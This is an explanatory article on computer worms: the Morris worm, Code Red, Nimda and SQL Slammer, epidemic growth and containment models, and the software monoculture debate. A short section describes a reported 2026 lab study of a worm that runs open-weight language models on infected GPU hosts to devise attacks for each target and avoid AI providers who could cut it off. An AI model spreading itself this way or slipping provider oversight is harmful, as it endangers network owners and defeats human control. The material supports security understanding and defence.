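# Computer worms that reason on the machines they infect, compared with Code Red, Nimda and SQL Slammer

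## How computer worms spread and what stops them

A computer worm is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another on its own. The first to cause trouble across the Internet appeared in 1988, and the best-known large ones, Code Red, Nimda and SQL Slammer, followed between 2001 and 2003. Their programmers wrote every attack before release, so each worm could infect only machines with the matching weaknesses. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that, inside a closed laboratory network, ran an AI language model on machines it had infected and used the model to work out an attack for each new target.

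A host is any computer or device on a network. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in software or its set-up that an attacker can use, and an exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are separate jobs that take different skills (Halstead and Righetti, 2026, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*). A patch is a software update that removes a vulnerability. After the vendor learns of a flaw, it needs time to write a patch and users take more time to install it, so hosts remain vulnerable throughout. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about, so no patch exists. A worm's vulnerable population is all the hosts it can infect, and an outbreak cannot grow larger than that.

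The distinction between a worm and a virus has never been fully settled. Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, gave the usual definition: a worm runs on its own and can send a full working copy of itself to other machines, while a virus is code that adds itself to another program and does nothing until that program runs. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, said that a virus needs human help to spread and a worm does not. The two definitions can conflict. Many early pieces of malware arrived as email attachments and spread only if someone opened them, and Halstead and Righetti count those as worms. Spafford traces the word "worm" to the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, and notes that researchers at Xerox built worms between 1979 and 1981 to do useful work across a network. Some of those worms escaped during tests.

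Every worm repeats one cycle. A copy on an infected host finds another host, perhaps by trying addresses at random or by reading the names of other machines stored on its own host. It gains access through a flaw, a guessed password or an existing trust relationship between the machines. It then transfers a copy of itself and starts it, and both copies continue searching. Most attempts fail, but this matters little because an infected host can keep trying as long as nobody interferes.

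### The Morris worm of 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide where it came from. The Internet then connected a little over 60,000 computers, most of them at universities and research centres. By the next morning the worm had disrupted NASA's Ames Research Center, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Berkeley and many other sites.

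Even this first example exploited several weaknesses. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeal ruling that upheld his conviction, lists four ways in: a flaw in a mail program, a flaw in a program that gives out user information, password guessing, and a "trusted hosts" feature that let a user of one machine into another without a password. The first two were software flaws in the ordinary sense, but the other two exploited how people had chosen their passwords and set up their machines, which no vendor could have patched.

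About three quarters of the computers on the Internet ran some version of Unix, by one Berkeley researcher's estimate, but the worm could infect only two kinds of machine, the VAX and the Sun-3. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that one of its four routes, an attack on the user-information program, worked only on VAX machines, though the worm also tried it on Suns.

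Nobody knows how many computers the Morris worm infected. The evidence for the famous figure of 6,000 is weak. According to GAO, someone took an MIT estimate that a tenth of its own machines were infected and applied the same share to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

The worm copied itself onto the same machines repeatedly until they slowed severely or crashed, but it destroyed no files. Morris had foreseen this problem and included a check for existing copies, but he worried that administrators would defeat the worm by making their machines falsely report that they already had one. According to the court, he therefore had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven, and badly underestimated how often the check would take place. Spafford, who worked from the decompiled program, says instead that one copy in seven skipped the check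 altogether. Eichin and Rochlis also found timing faults that made the check unreliable, and they regard reinfection as the worm's undoing because people noticed the overloaded machines.

Programmers at Berkeley published a first set of countermeasures by 5 a.m. the next day and patches for both software flaws by late that night. Eichin and Rochlis rate the mail fix, the user-information fix and the password changes as effective only in combination, because the worm could still spread through any route left open. Many sites shut off their mail, which blocked warnings about the worm without stopping it. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the clogged network delivered it too late to help. Most sites were clean by Friday evening, two days after the release. Having four routes made the worm harder to stop, but it could not devise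 another once people had identified them all.

The court put clean-up costs at $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

### How fast a worm grows

The standard model of worm growth comes from the study of epidemics. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived it for Code Red and found that it gave a reasonable first approximation to the traffic one site had recorded. Let *i* be the infected share of the vulnerable population, running from 0 to 1, and let *K* be the number of new hosts that one infected host can find and infect per hour at the very start, when nearly every vulnerable host is still clean. As the worm spreads, a growing share of its attempts land on hosts that already have it, so each infected host manages only *K*(1 − *i*) new infections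 per hour. Multiplying by the share of hosts doing the infecting gives the rate of growth:

di/dt = K i (1 − i)

While *i* is small the last factor is close to 1, and growth is exponential. The number of infected hosts then doubles in a fixed time, ln 2 / *K*, or about 0.69 / *K*. When *i* gets near 1 the last factor shrinks towards zero and the curve flattens, because almost nobody is left to infect. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

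i = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

where *t* is the time and *T* is the moment at which half of the vulnerable population has the worm.

A hypothetical worm with *K* equal to 1 per hour starts from a single machine in a population of 100,000 vulnerable hosts. Infections double about every 42 minutes at first. After seven hours the worm has infected only 1% of the hosts, and someone watching the totals might think it a minor nuisance. It reaches half of them four and a half hours later, and 99% after about another four and a half hours. With the same *K* and ten times as many vulnerable hosts, the worm would take only 2.3 hours longer to infect the same share.

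For a worm that tries addresses at random, *K* depends mainly on how many attempts a host makes per hour and how likely each attempt is to hit a vulnerable host. A worm that exploits common software therefore spreads faster and has more hosts to infect. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) considers an organisation with 256 vulnerable machines, where one attempt in 512 finds a victim. At one attempt per second, it puts the doubling time at about 8.5 minutes, with every vulnerable machine infected in under two hours. That doubling time is the 512 seconds one host needs to find one victim. The formula above gives just under six minutes, because new victims begin attacking before the 512 seconds are up. At one attempt per minute, the paper's doubling time is 8.5 hours, which gives people a chance to notice and respond.

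The equation is simple because Staniford and colleagues assume that *K* is the same for every host whatever its speed or connection, that the worm picks targets at random, that firewalls have no effect, and that the number of vulnerable hosts stays constant. They also assume that an infected host stays infected. This last assumption is acceptable for the first hours of a fast outbreak but wrong over days, and it leaves out the most useful fact about worms, that they can fail.

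### Why some outbreaks die out

Suppose that defenders clean or disconnect infected hosts at a rate *r*, so that a host stays infectious for 1/*r* hours on average, and that a cleaned host cannot catch the worm again. Write *s* for the share of the vulnerable population that is still open to infection. Then

di/dt = K i s − r i

At the start *s* is close to 1, so the right-hand side is roughly (*K* − *r*) *i*. The infected share grows if *K* is larger than *r* and shrinks if *K* is smaller. Epidemiologists state this condition using the basic reproduction number, *R*₀, which is the number of new infections that one infected host causes when every other host is susceptible. Here *R*₀ is the infection rate, *K*, multiplied by the average time a host stays infected, 1/*r*, which gives *K*/*r*.

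For the earlier worm with *K* equal to 1 per hour, *R*₀ is 2 if defenders take two hours on average to clean a host. The worm still spreads, but its doubling time rises from 42 minutes to 83. If defenders take only half an hour, *R*₀ is 0.5. A hundred infected hosts then cause about 50 new infections, those cause 25, those cause 12 or 13, and the total number of new infections reaches about a hundred before the spread stops. The worm's code and the hosts' vulnerability are the same in both cases. The spread stops in the second case because each infected host infects, on average, fewer than one other before it is cleaned.

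Patching hosts before the worm arrives also lowers *R*₀. If a share *p* of the vulnerable hosts is patched, a randomly searching worm finds fewer victims and *R*₀ falls to (1 − *p*) times its old value. With an *R*₀ of 2, patching half the vulnerable hosts brings it down to 1, and the other half gets most of the benefit without being patched. With an *R*₀ of 10, reaching 1 requires patching 90% of them.

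Weaver and colleagues built their defence around this threshold. A worm that searches at random makes many connections, most of which fail, and this pattern makes it detectable whatever flaw it exploits. They designed network equipment to cut off a machine after fewer than ten such attempts. If one address in 256 belongs to a vulnerable host, ten attempts find 0.04 victims on average, and the worm dies out. If one address in five does, ten attempts find two, and the worm still grows exponentially. The method needs no advance knowledge of the attack, but it works only against worms that search at random.

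Real worms spread less regularly than standard epidemic models assume. In *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) fitted several models to 15 recorded runs of WannaCry, a worm that struck in 2017. They found that infected hosts went quiet for irregular periods and then resumed, and that a model with an extra "dormant" state fitted the recordings better than the standard ones did. In their equations, defenders remove only active hosts, so a dormant period delays an outbreak without changing the total number of infections a host causes. Carpenter's *Cyber Power Through Propagation Control* similarly finds that, when intruders break into a company network, a delay before they spread further changes the speed of spread but not the threshold, which is the transmission rate divided by the combined rates of isolation and recovery.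 Carpenter's finding is theoretical and not based on data.

The shape of the network also matters, because many hosts can reach only some of the others. Draief, Ganesh and Massoulie, in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, show that a small outbreak stays small if the ratio of the cure rate to the infection rate is larger than the network's spectral radius, a measure of how well connected it is. If every host has ten neighbours, the spectral radius is ten, so to meet this condition defenders must clean a host more than ten times as fast as the worm crosses any one link. Cutting links between parts of a network lowers the cure rate they need.

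### What a language model adds

A language model is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that takes in text and produces more of it, including working computer code. Training produces a huge set of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Running it to get output is called inference, which is much faster on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations at once. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access to the model over the Internet, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. An agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes and returns the results, so that it can work on a task over many steps and try another approach when something fails.

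A worm like Code Red used every captured host in the same way, as another place to search and attack from. The worm that Guan and colleagues built also uses captured hosts with a suitable GPU for reasoning, by running a copy of an open-weight model on each one. Hosts too weak to run a model still extend the worm's reach into new parts of the network, and they send their reasoning tasks to a host that can run one. Because the model runs on the victims' hardware and electricity, the attacker needs no account with an AI company that could notice the traffic and cut it off. Defenders also have no central machine to seize, since each captured GPU host can reason independently.

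The growth equation still applies to such a worm, but its terms no longer depend on a list of attacks fixed at release. The vulnerable population is every host the model can find a way into, and *K* must account for the time the model spends reasoning about each host.

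## Code Red, Nimda and SQL Slammer, 2001 to 2003

The large worms of 2001 to 2003 exploited flaws in Microsoft software for which Microsoft had already released patches. They were therefore not zero-day attacks, although people often remember them that way.

Code Red attacked Internet Information Services (IIS), Microsoft's web server. Microsoft announced the flaw and its patch on 18 June 2001 in *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001), 24 days before the first version of the worm appeared and 31 days before the version that spread worldwide. *Code-Red*, a detailed study of the outbreak by Moore, Shannon and Brown, dates the patch to 26 June, but the bulletin's revision history starts on 18 June. Even the later date is 16 days before the worm appeared. The gap between patch and worm was much longer for Slammer, which struck six months after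 Microsoft's bulletin on the database flaw, dated 24 July 2002 (Microsoft, 2002).

Nimda is harder to date because it used several flaws. Dacey (2003), in *Information Security*, GAO testimony to Congress, says a patch was released the month before the worm. At least one of the flaws was older than that, since its number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities dates from 2000. CERT/CC (2001), an Internet security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had already warned about flaws in mail and web-server software that Nimda later used.

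| Worm | Software attacked | Patch published | Worm appeared | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, first version | IIS web server | 18 June 2001 | 12 July 2001 | 24 days |
| Code Red, second version | IIS web server | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 days |
| Code Red II | IIS web server | 18 June 2001 | 4 August 2001 | 47 days |
| Nimda | IIS, and software for reading mail and web pages | August 2001 or earlier | 18 September 2001 | weeks or more |
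| Slammer | SQL Server 2000 and its desktop edition | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 days |

In 2001, many owners of vulnerable machines did not know they had anything to patch. Windows 2000 Server installed the web server by default. The flaw was in a component of an indexing service, and Microsoft warned that attackers could exploit it even on machines where that service was not running.

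### Code Red

The first version of Code Red did little damage because its author made a mistake in how it chose random addresses. Programs usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that computes each number from the one before, so the starting value, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. Because every copy of the worm used the same seeds, each newly infected host tried the same lists of addresses in the same order as every host before it. It mostly reached machines that were already infected or could not be infected, and extra infected hosts added almost nothing to the search. According to Staniford and colleagues, infections rose in a straight line instead of exponentially.

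The mistake also gave researchers a way to recognise the worm. Moore and colleagues were recording traffic to a block containing one 256th of all Internet addresses, and noticed hosts that all contacted the same 23 addresses in it. They then worked through the worm's code and found that its lists included exactly those 23 addresses from the block. The first three hosts to contact the block were on none of the lists, so Moore and colleagues believe that the worm's author broke into them directly to start it spreading. One was in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one in Atlanta and one apparently in Foshan, in southern China.

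Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret, researchers at the security company eEye, spent a night taking the worm apart. They named it Code Red after the soft drink they were drinking and because the worm put the words "Hacked by Chinese" on some websites. Moore and colleagues found no evidence for or against Chinese involvement.

A second version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It was almost the same program, but each copy started from a different seed, so it searched a different list of addresses. It infected 359,104 hosts in under 14 hours, with a peak rate of more than 2,000 a minute. CERT/CC (2001), working from its own reports, put the number at more than 250,000 in nine hours.

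The larger figure is the number of Internet addresses that sent at least two connection attempts to nonexistent machines on the monitored networks. This is a reasonable measure over a single day, though it misses machines that share one public address with others on a private network. Over longer periods it badly overcounts, because many Internet providers gave a customer's machine a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Between 2 and 16 August, Moore and colleagues saw about two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than 143,000 active in the same ten minutes.

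The worm stopped spreading at midnight UTC, at the end of its first day, because its author had programmed it to spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flood the White House website with traffic for about a week, and then lie dormant. By then it had already infected most of the hosts it was going to find. Staniford and colleagues saw the number of active copies level off a few hours before midnight.

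Rhodes (2001), GAO's chief technologist, collected reports of the harm in *Information Security*, testimony given to Congress that August. The White House changed its website's numerical address to escape the flood of traffic. The Defense Department briefly shut its public websites, the Treasury's Financial Management Service disconnected itself from the Internet, and infected systems at FedEx delayed packages. Some printers, modems and routers, which the worm could not infect, crashed when an infected host tried to send it to them.

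All the cost estimates come from one firm, Computer Economics. It put the damage at more than $2.4 billion by late August, and Moore and colleagues cite it for a total of $2.6 billion that includes Code Red II. These sums cover lost productivity as well as repairs, and productivity losses are largely guesswork. The firm also estimated that the worm had infected 975,000 servers. If it counted addresses over several weeks, it counted many machines more than once.

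The victims that Moore and colleagues could identify were mainly home and small-business machines, although most of the attention at the time went to large companies. In the first week of August, about 21% of active infected hosts had names that marked them as home or small-business connections, and only 0.5% had names typical of web servers. More than half had no name. The number of active hosts rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the afternoon and evening. Companies do not usually turn off their web servers at night, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many of these hosts were office desktops whose users did not know they were running a web server. Expertise did not guarantee protection, since the parts of the network with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

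### How quickly owners patched

Restarting a host removed Code Red, which existed only in memory, but left the flaw in place. CAIDA, the Internet measurement group that produced the *Code-Red* study, describes machines that were infected on 19 July while their owners were installing the patch.

To measure how people responded, Moore and colleagues chose 10,000 of the hosts that the worm had infected on 19 July and checked whether they still had the flaw, repeating this each day from 24 July to 28 August. In the last week of July, the number of patched hosts grew by an average of 1.5% a day, despite widespread news warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. Only 32% of hosts had the patch when the worm returned, but the share then rose to 64%.

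Patching rates differed greatly between countries. By 14 August owners had patched 66% of the infected hosts in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues attributed the gap to poor communication with countries that do not speak English. Their figures fit this explanation only loosely, since Germany reached 56% while Australia, at 37%, was behind the Netherlands and Japan. American universities and colleges had the highest rate, with 81% of hosts under the .edu domain patched.

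The worm returned on 1 August because hosts with wrongly set clocks had kept it going. Staniford and colleagues estimate that each infected host found about 0.7 new victims an hour early on, compared with 1.8 in July, and infer that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable hosts in between. The survey's much lower figure of 32% fits the size of the second outbreak better. If owners had fixed more than half, fewer than 180,000 of July's hosts would have been left, yet Moore and colleagues counted about 275,000 infected addresses by the end of the day. Some sites may have slowed the worm by blocking web traffic without installing the patch.

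### Code Red II

On 4 August a different worm began spreading through the same IIS flaw. Its code was unrelated to Code Red's, though it contained the name "CodeRedII". It could infect only Windows 2000 hosts and crashed machines running the older Windows NT.

Code Red II sent one attempt in eight to an address chosen from the whole Internet and the rest to addresses close to the infected host's own. Neighbouring machines often belong to the same organisation and run the same software, so a nearby attempt is more likely to find a vulnerable machine. Once the worm was past an organisation's firewall, it could also spread quickly inside. The growth equation assumes that every vulnerable host is equally likely to be the next target. Because Code Red II broke that assumption, Staniford and colleagues did not try to fit the equation to it.

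Rhodes considered the worm potentially more damaging than Code Red, although it defaced no websites and launched no flooding attacks, because it left an opening through which any attacker could take over the host. Restarting the machine did not close the opening, and GAO advised erasing the disk and reinstalling everything. The worm also waited about a day after infecting a host before spreading from it, so an owner who noticed the sudden traffic and checked the logs for that time would find nothing unusual.

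Code Red II was programmed to stop on 1 October 2001, and it did. Code Red paused each month but had no end date. Staniford and colleagues found that it was still returning slightly stronger each month, and they could not explain why. By then, 139,000 different Code Red hosts and 125,000 Code Red II hosts had attacked the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory alone.

### Nimda

Nimda appeared on 18 September 2001. Code Red and Code Red II had each depended on a single flaw, but CERT/CC listed five ways in which Nimda spread:

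- by email
- through web pages on infected servers
- through folders that machines shared over a network
- through a flaw in the IIS web server
- through openings that Code Red II and another earlier worm had left behind

Nimda could infect desktop computers running any version of Windows from 95 to 2000, as well as servers. Patching the web server blocked only one of Nimda's routes of infection. An organisation that had installed the patch after Code Red II but had not removed its backdoor was still exposed to Nimda.

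The routes also complemented one another. Firewalls that blocked connections from outside usually still let mail through, leaving the mail server to filter it. Mail servers detected malware by comparing it with known samples, and nobody had a sample of Nimda for the first minutes or hours of the outbreak. Staniford and colleagues describe how this let the worm into internal networks, where it could use shared folders and unprotected web servers to spread. At the Berkeley laboratory, connection attempts from infected hosts rose from almost none to nearly 100 a second in half an hour.

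Nimda spread by some routes that needed a person to open an email or visit a web page, and by others that needed no human help. GAO separates worms from viruses by whether they need human help, so Nimda was both by its definition.

The number of computers Nimda infected is much less certain than the number for Code Red. Dacey says only that Nimda reportedly infected hundreds of thousands. The Berkeley laboratory saw attacks from 63,000 Nimda hosts over several months, but it could detect only hosts that attacked web servers and missed those that spread the worm in other ways. About 20,000 of the hosts that attacked the laboratory had carried two of the three worms of 2001, and 1,000 had carried all three. Their owners had either never fixed the machines or fixed only part of the problem.

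CERT/CC's first analysis of Nimda found no code written to destroy data. The harm came from the worm's traffic, which overloaded some networks and mail systems, and from the cost of cleaning up. Nimda altered web pages and programs on each host, so CERT/CC advised owners to erase the disk, reinstall the system from trusted copies and apply the patches before reconnecting. The worm had no built-in end date. It tried to send a new round of mail every ten days and was still circulating months later.

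Nimda could infect more machines than a worm with only one of its five routes, but like the Morris worm, it could not add routes after its release.

### SQL Slammer

Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, when it was Friday night in the United States. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000, a database program, and in a smaller desktop edition of the same software. David Litchfield, a security researcher, had found the flaw the year before.

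Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimate in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that the number of hosts infected by Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They give a doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red. After about three minutes, Slammer's copies were together trying more than 55 million addresses a second, and within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts.

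Researchers counted 74,856 addresses infected by Slammer in the first half hour. The true number was certainly higher, because Slammer's author had also made mistakes with random numbers. Each copy could reach only part of the Internet, and many never tried an address that the researchers were watching. But the copies started from different seeds, so together they covered every address, which the first version of Code Red had failed to do.

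The same mistakes affect the 90% figure. Moore and colleagues could not record when each host caught the worm, and their best data, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, stopped after 2 minutes and 40 seconds. They could measure the total rate of attempts well and used it to work out how much of the Internet the worm had covered. The figure is therefore an estimate, not a count of infected hosts, but several independent sets of data support the general picture of a worldwide outbreak within minutes.

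Slammer carried no code to destroy or steal anything, but infected machines sent out copies so fast that they filled their organisations' connections and crashed network equipment, sometimes when only a few machines at a site were infected. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, the journal version of the study, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) mention failures in the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, and in part of Bank of America's cash machine network. Airlines cancelled flights. According to Dacey, the worm got into a nuclear power plant's network and disrupted two important systems there. News reports said that it had also infected some of Microsoft's machines.

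Network operators reacted quickly by normal standards. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, although *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* puts the start of a substantial response at two to three hours. Slammer was easy to block because its packets were easy to recognise and used a port that carried little other important traffic. A worm that spread through ordinary web traffic would have forced operators to choose between letting it through and cutting off their users. Blocking relieved the networks over the following hours, but it prevented almost no infections because nearly every vulnerable host was already infected when blocking began.

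### Waiting for replies and running out of bandwidth

Code Red's second version and Slammer both looked for victims by trying random addresses. They spread at different speeds because of what each attempt involved.

A host infected with Code Red had to open a connection before it could send the worm, so it sent a short request and waited for the other machine to answer. Most addresses chosen at random lead to no machine that will answer, so most attempts ended only when the host gave up waiting. Code Red ran 99 searches at once to make up for this, but Weaver and colleagues estimate that it still made only about six attempts a second. Each search therefore took about 16 seconds per attempt, nearly all of it spent waiting. A faster Internet connection would have made little difference. Running many more searches at once would not have helped much either, because the computer would have used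 up its memory and processing time switching between them.

The *Code-Red* study reports about 11 attempts a second, but the lower figure of six fits the growth equation better. With 359,000 vulnerable hosts among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, roughly one attempt in 12,000 finds a victim. An infected host making six attempts a second would therefore find 1.8 victims an hour, which matches the rate that Staniford and colleagues fitted to the July outbreak. At 11 attempts a second, it would find 3.3. The higher figure may count packets rather than attempts, since a host that gets no answer normally repeats its request.

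The program that Slammer attacked accepted single packets, the units in which networks carry data, from any machine without a connection. The whole worm fitted into one packet. It was 376 bytes long, or 404 with the addressing information that a packet needs, compared with about 4,000 bytes for Code Red and about 60,000 for Nimda. An infected host could therefore send a complete copy of Slammer to one address and go on to the next without waiting to find out whether a machine was there.

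Slammer sent copies of itself as fast as the host and its Internet connection could carry them. Each copy was a single packet of 404 bytes, or 3,232 bits, so a connection of 100 million bits a second could carry about 31,000 copies a second. The fastest host that Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 a second. Infected hosts across the Internet averaged about 4,000 a second in the early phase, nearly 700 times Code Red's rate.

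Slammer's vulnerable population was smaller than Code Red's, so each attempt was less likely to succeed, but an infected host still found about seven new victims a minute at the start, compared with fewer than two an hour for a Code Red host. At 4,000 attempts a second, a host would find only about four victims a minute in a population of 75,000. Finding seven would take a population of about 125,000, which roughly supports the researchers' view that their count of 75,000 was too low.

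### Counting the doublings

A worm that starts from one host and keeps doubling needs about 18.5 doublings to reach Code Red's 359,000 hosts and about 16.2 to reach Slammer's 75,000. Code Red, doubling every 37 minutes, would take 11.4 hours, while Slammer, doubling every 8.5 seconds, would take 2.3 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from the doubling time, since Slammer needed almost as many doublings as Code Red.

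Both published doubling times are probably too long. Slammer's 8.5 seconds is the average time one host needs to find one victim at a rate of seven victims a minute. The growth equation turns that rate into a doubling time of about 6 seconds. For Code Red, the rate of 1.6 victims an hour in the *Code-Red* study gives a doubling time of 26 minutes instead of 37. With these values, the two sums come to 8 hours for Code Red and 1.6 minutes for Slammer.

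The record of 19 July fits the shorter time better. The curve in the *Code-Red* study shows half of the vulnerable hosts infected by 16:00 UTC. Counting back 8 hours puts the release at 08:00, while 11.4 hours puts it at about 04:30. Researchers first noticed the new version at about 10:00. If the worm started from several hosts at once, the calculated release would be even closer to that time. The comparison between the worms hardly changes, because the same correction applies to both.

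A worm's growth slows as fewer vulnerable machines remain uninfected, so the times above show when a worm that follows the growth equation would have infected half of the vulnerable machines. Doubling every 8.5 seconds, Slammer would have infected half of its victims after 2.3 minutes and 90% less than half a minute later.

The real worm spread more slowly than this curve predicts because it ran out of bandwidth before it ran out of vulnerable hosts. Weaver and colleagues found that its growth followed the equation for about the first 40 seconds. Within the first minute, copies on the same local networks were competing for the same connections, so each new infection added less scanning than the one before. Some networks failed under the load, which cut off the copies inside them. If 75,000 hosts shared the peak of 55 million attempts a second, each averaged about 730, compared with 4,000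 at the start. The growth equation treats *K* as fixed, but Slammer's own traffic reduced it.

### The forecast of 2002

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had predicted worms of this speed the year before, in the paper that fitted the growth equation to Code Red. They argued that a worm could infect most or all of the machines vulnerable to it in a few minutes to an hour, or in tens of seconds in an extreme case. No response that depended on people could work in that time. They wanted governments to set up a permanent body, modeled on the US Centers for Disease Control, to watch for worms and study them.

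Slammer confirmed the first part of the forecast within a year, by simpler means than the forecasters had expected. Weaver and colleagues, who included all three forecasters, looked in Slammer for signs of the special methods described in the 2002 paper and found none. The worm had spread by searching at random without waiting for replies. They concluded that any defence against such a worm would have between 30 seconds and a minute to act, and would have to be automatic.

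Slammer's speed also put less common software at risk. Security researchers had not worried much about programs that ran on fewer than about 20,000 machines, because a worm searching at random would take too long to find them. At Code Red's scanning rate, a worm with 20,000 vulnerable hosts would need about four days to infect half of them, long enough for people to notice and respond. Moore and colleagues calculated that at Slammer's rate, the same worm could infect all of them in under an hour.

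## Why worms with one flaw ran out of targets, 2003 to 2017

Slammer stopped growing because it had almost no hosts left to infect. Its copies kept sending packets, but nearly every machine they reached either had the worm already or did not run the database software it attacked. A worm with a single exploit can infect only hosts that have the matching flaw and that it can reach over the network. Spreading faster lets it infect those hosts sooner but does not increase their number.

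The worms of 2001 to 2003 infected a small share of the Internet's computers. The Internet Systems Consortium's survey counted 317.6 million hosts in January 2005, according to InternetNews' *The Ever-Expanding Web* (2005). The count had grown by 36.3% and 35.8% in the two years before that, which puts the total for January 2003 at about 172 million. Slammer's 75,000 known victims were therefore about one host in 2,300. Code Red's 359,000 were about one in 350, since the Internet had some 126 million hosts in July 2001. These ratios are rough because the survey counted numerical addresses that had a name attached, so it missed many machines that shared an address. But even if the true number of hosts was very different, Slammer, the fastest worm of its time, left well over 99% of the Internet's computers uninfected.

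### What extra flaws add

A worm that carries exploits for several flaws can infect any host that has at least one of them. Suppose there are three flaws, each on 5% of hosts, and that they are independent, meaning that a host with one flaw is no more likely than any other host to have the next. A host lacks any given flaw with probability 0.95, and lacks all three with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.857. The worm can infect the rest:

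1 − 0.95³ = 0.143, or 14.3%

If each of *n* flaws is on a share *q* of hosts, the share of hosts with at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Each extra flaw adds a little less than the one before, because some of the hosts that have it are already exposed. If each flaw is on 5% of hosts, ten flaws expose 40% of hosts. It takes 14 to expose half and 45 to expose 90%.

An attacker does nearly as well as possible when the flaws occur independently of one another. Three flaws, each present on 5% of hosts, can expose at most 15% of hosts, and only if no host has more than one. If the same machines have all three, the exposed share stays at 5% because the second and third exploits give the worm no new targets.

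Real flaws tend to occur together on the same machines. If the Code Red, Code Red II and Nimda infections recorded at the Berkeley laboratory in 2001 had been spread independently across 126 million hosts, fewer than 300 machines would have had two of the worms, and probably none would have had all three. The laboratory recorded about 20,000 with two and 1,000 with all three.

Much of that overlap comes from shared software, since all three worms attacked the same web server and the two Code Reds used the same flaw. The rest comes from owners, because people who skip one patch tend to skip others. According to *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the many ordinary users who did not understand their machines fell behind on patches, and so did the few people running critical systems, who could not risk a patch breaking something. Microsoft was issuing a patch about every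 six days that year.

Clustering of this kind lowers the maximum share of hosts a worm can infect. If all the flawed hosts belong to a neglected tenth of the population, and each flaw is on half of the machines in that tenth, three flaws expose 8.75% of all hosts, compared with 14.3% if the flaws were spread independently. The neglected machines are also harder to protect, because fixing one flaw often leaves another open.

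### The monoculture debate

In farming, a monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, all of which one disease can destroy. In computing, it is a large number of hosts that run the same software and so share its flaws. *CyberInsecurity* applied the idea to Microsoft in September 2003, eight months after Slammer. The report was published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case. The association said the seven security specialists who wrote the report had reached their conclusions independently.

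Geer and colleagues distinguish random faults from attacks that spread. A spare machine protects against random faults because two machines seldom break at once, but a worm can infect both if they share the same flaw. Protecting against that requires a different kind of machine. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002, so a worm's writer could usually assume that a target ran it. Most new computers were also going to people with little technical skill, who were the least able to defend them.

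The report's main proposal was that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. Another was that Microsoft should publish the specifications other companies needed to make compatible software.

Some of the supporting argument was weak. Geer and colleagues inferred the number of flaws from code length instead of counting them. They squared estimates that Microsoft's code was four to six times as long as its competitors' and concluded that its systems should be assumed to have 15 to 35 times as many flaws. They also said Nimda and Slammer spread because nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities. This is wrong for Slammer, which infected only about one host in 2,300.

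The growth equation gives a rough estimate of the effect of a 50% cap. If half of Slammer's victims had run a different database program, random attempts would have found a victim half as often, so infections would have doubled every 17 seconds instead of every 8.5. The worm would have infected half of the smaller population in a little over four minutes instead of 2.3, which is still much too fast for people to respond. A cap is more useful against a worm whose *R*₀ is below 2, because halving the number of vulnerable hosts then ends the outbreak.

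Geer's December 2005 follow-up, *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, cites a lower danger point. Sean Gorman of George Mason University had found that conditions worsened sharply once a single platform reached 43% of the computers communicating with one another. The threshold varies by worm, and in the simple model it is 43% only for a worm whose *R*₀ would be 2.3 if every host ran the same platform.

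Critics answered that hosts running the same system still differ from one another. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) noted that organisations with firewalls on individual machines came through Blaster, a Windows worm of August 2003, fairly well, and that those that had installed the patch were safe from it. Bruce Schneier, one of the seven specialists behind *CyberInsecurity*, later accepted much of this. His *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) points out that the Storm worm infected between one and ten million of more than a billion possible victims, because machines with the same operating system had different patches, firewalls and antivirus programs.

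Schneier also thought the original report had played down the drawbacks of diversity. A company that runs half its machines on Windows and half on Linux needs staff who know both, and one system set up by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff. Potato farmers in South America grow hundreds of varieties, but a company can realistically run only two or three operating systems. He still considered monoculture dangerous, but thought protecting existing systems mattered more.

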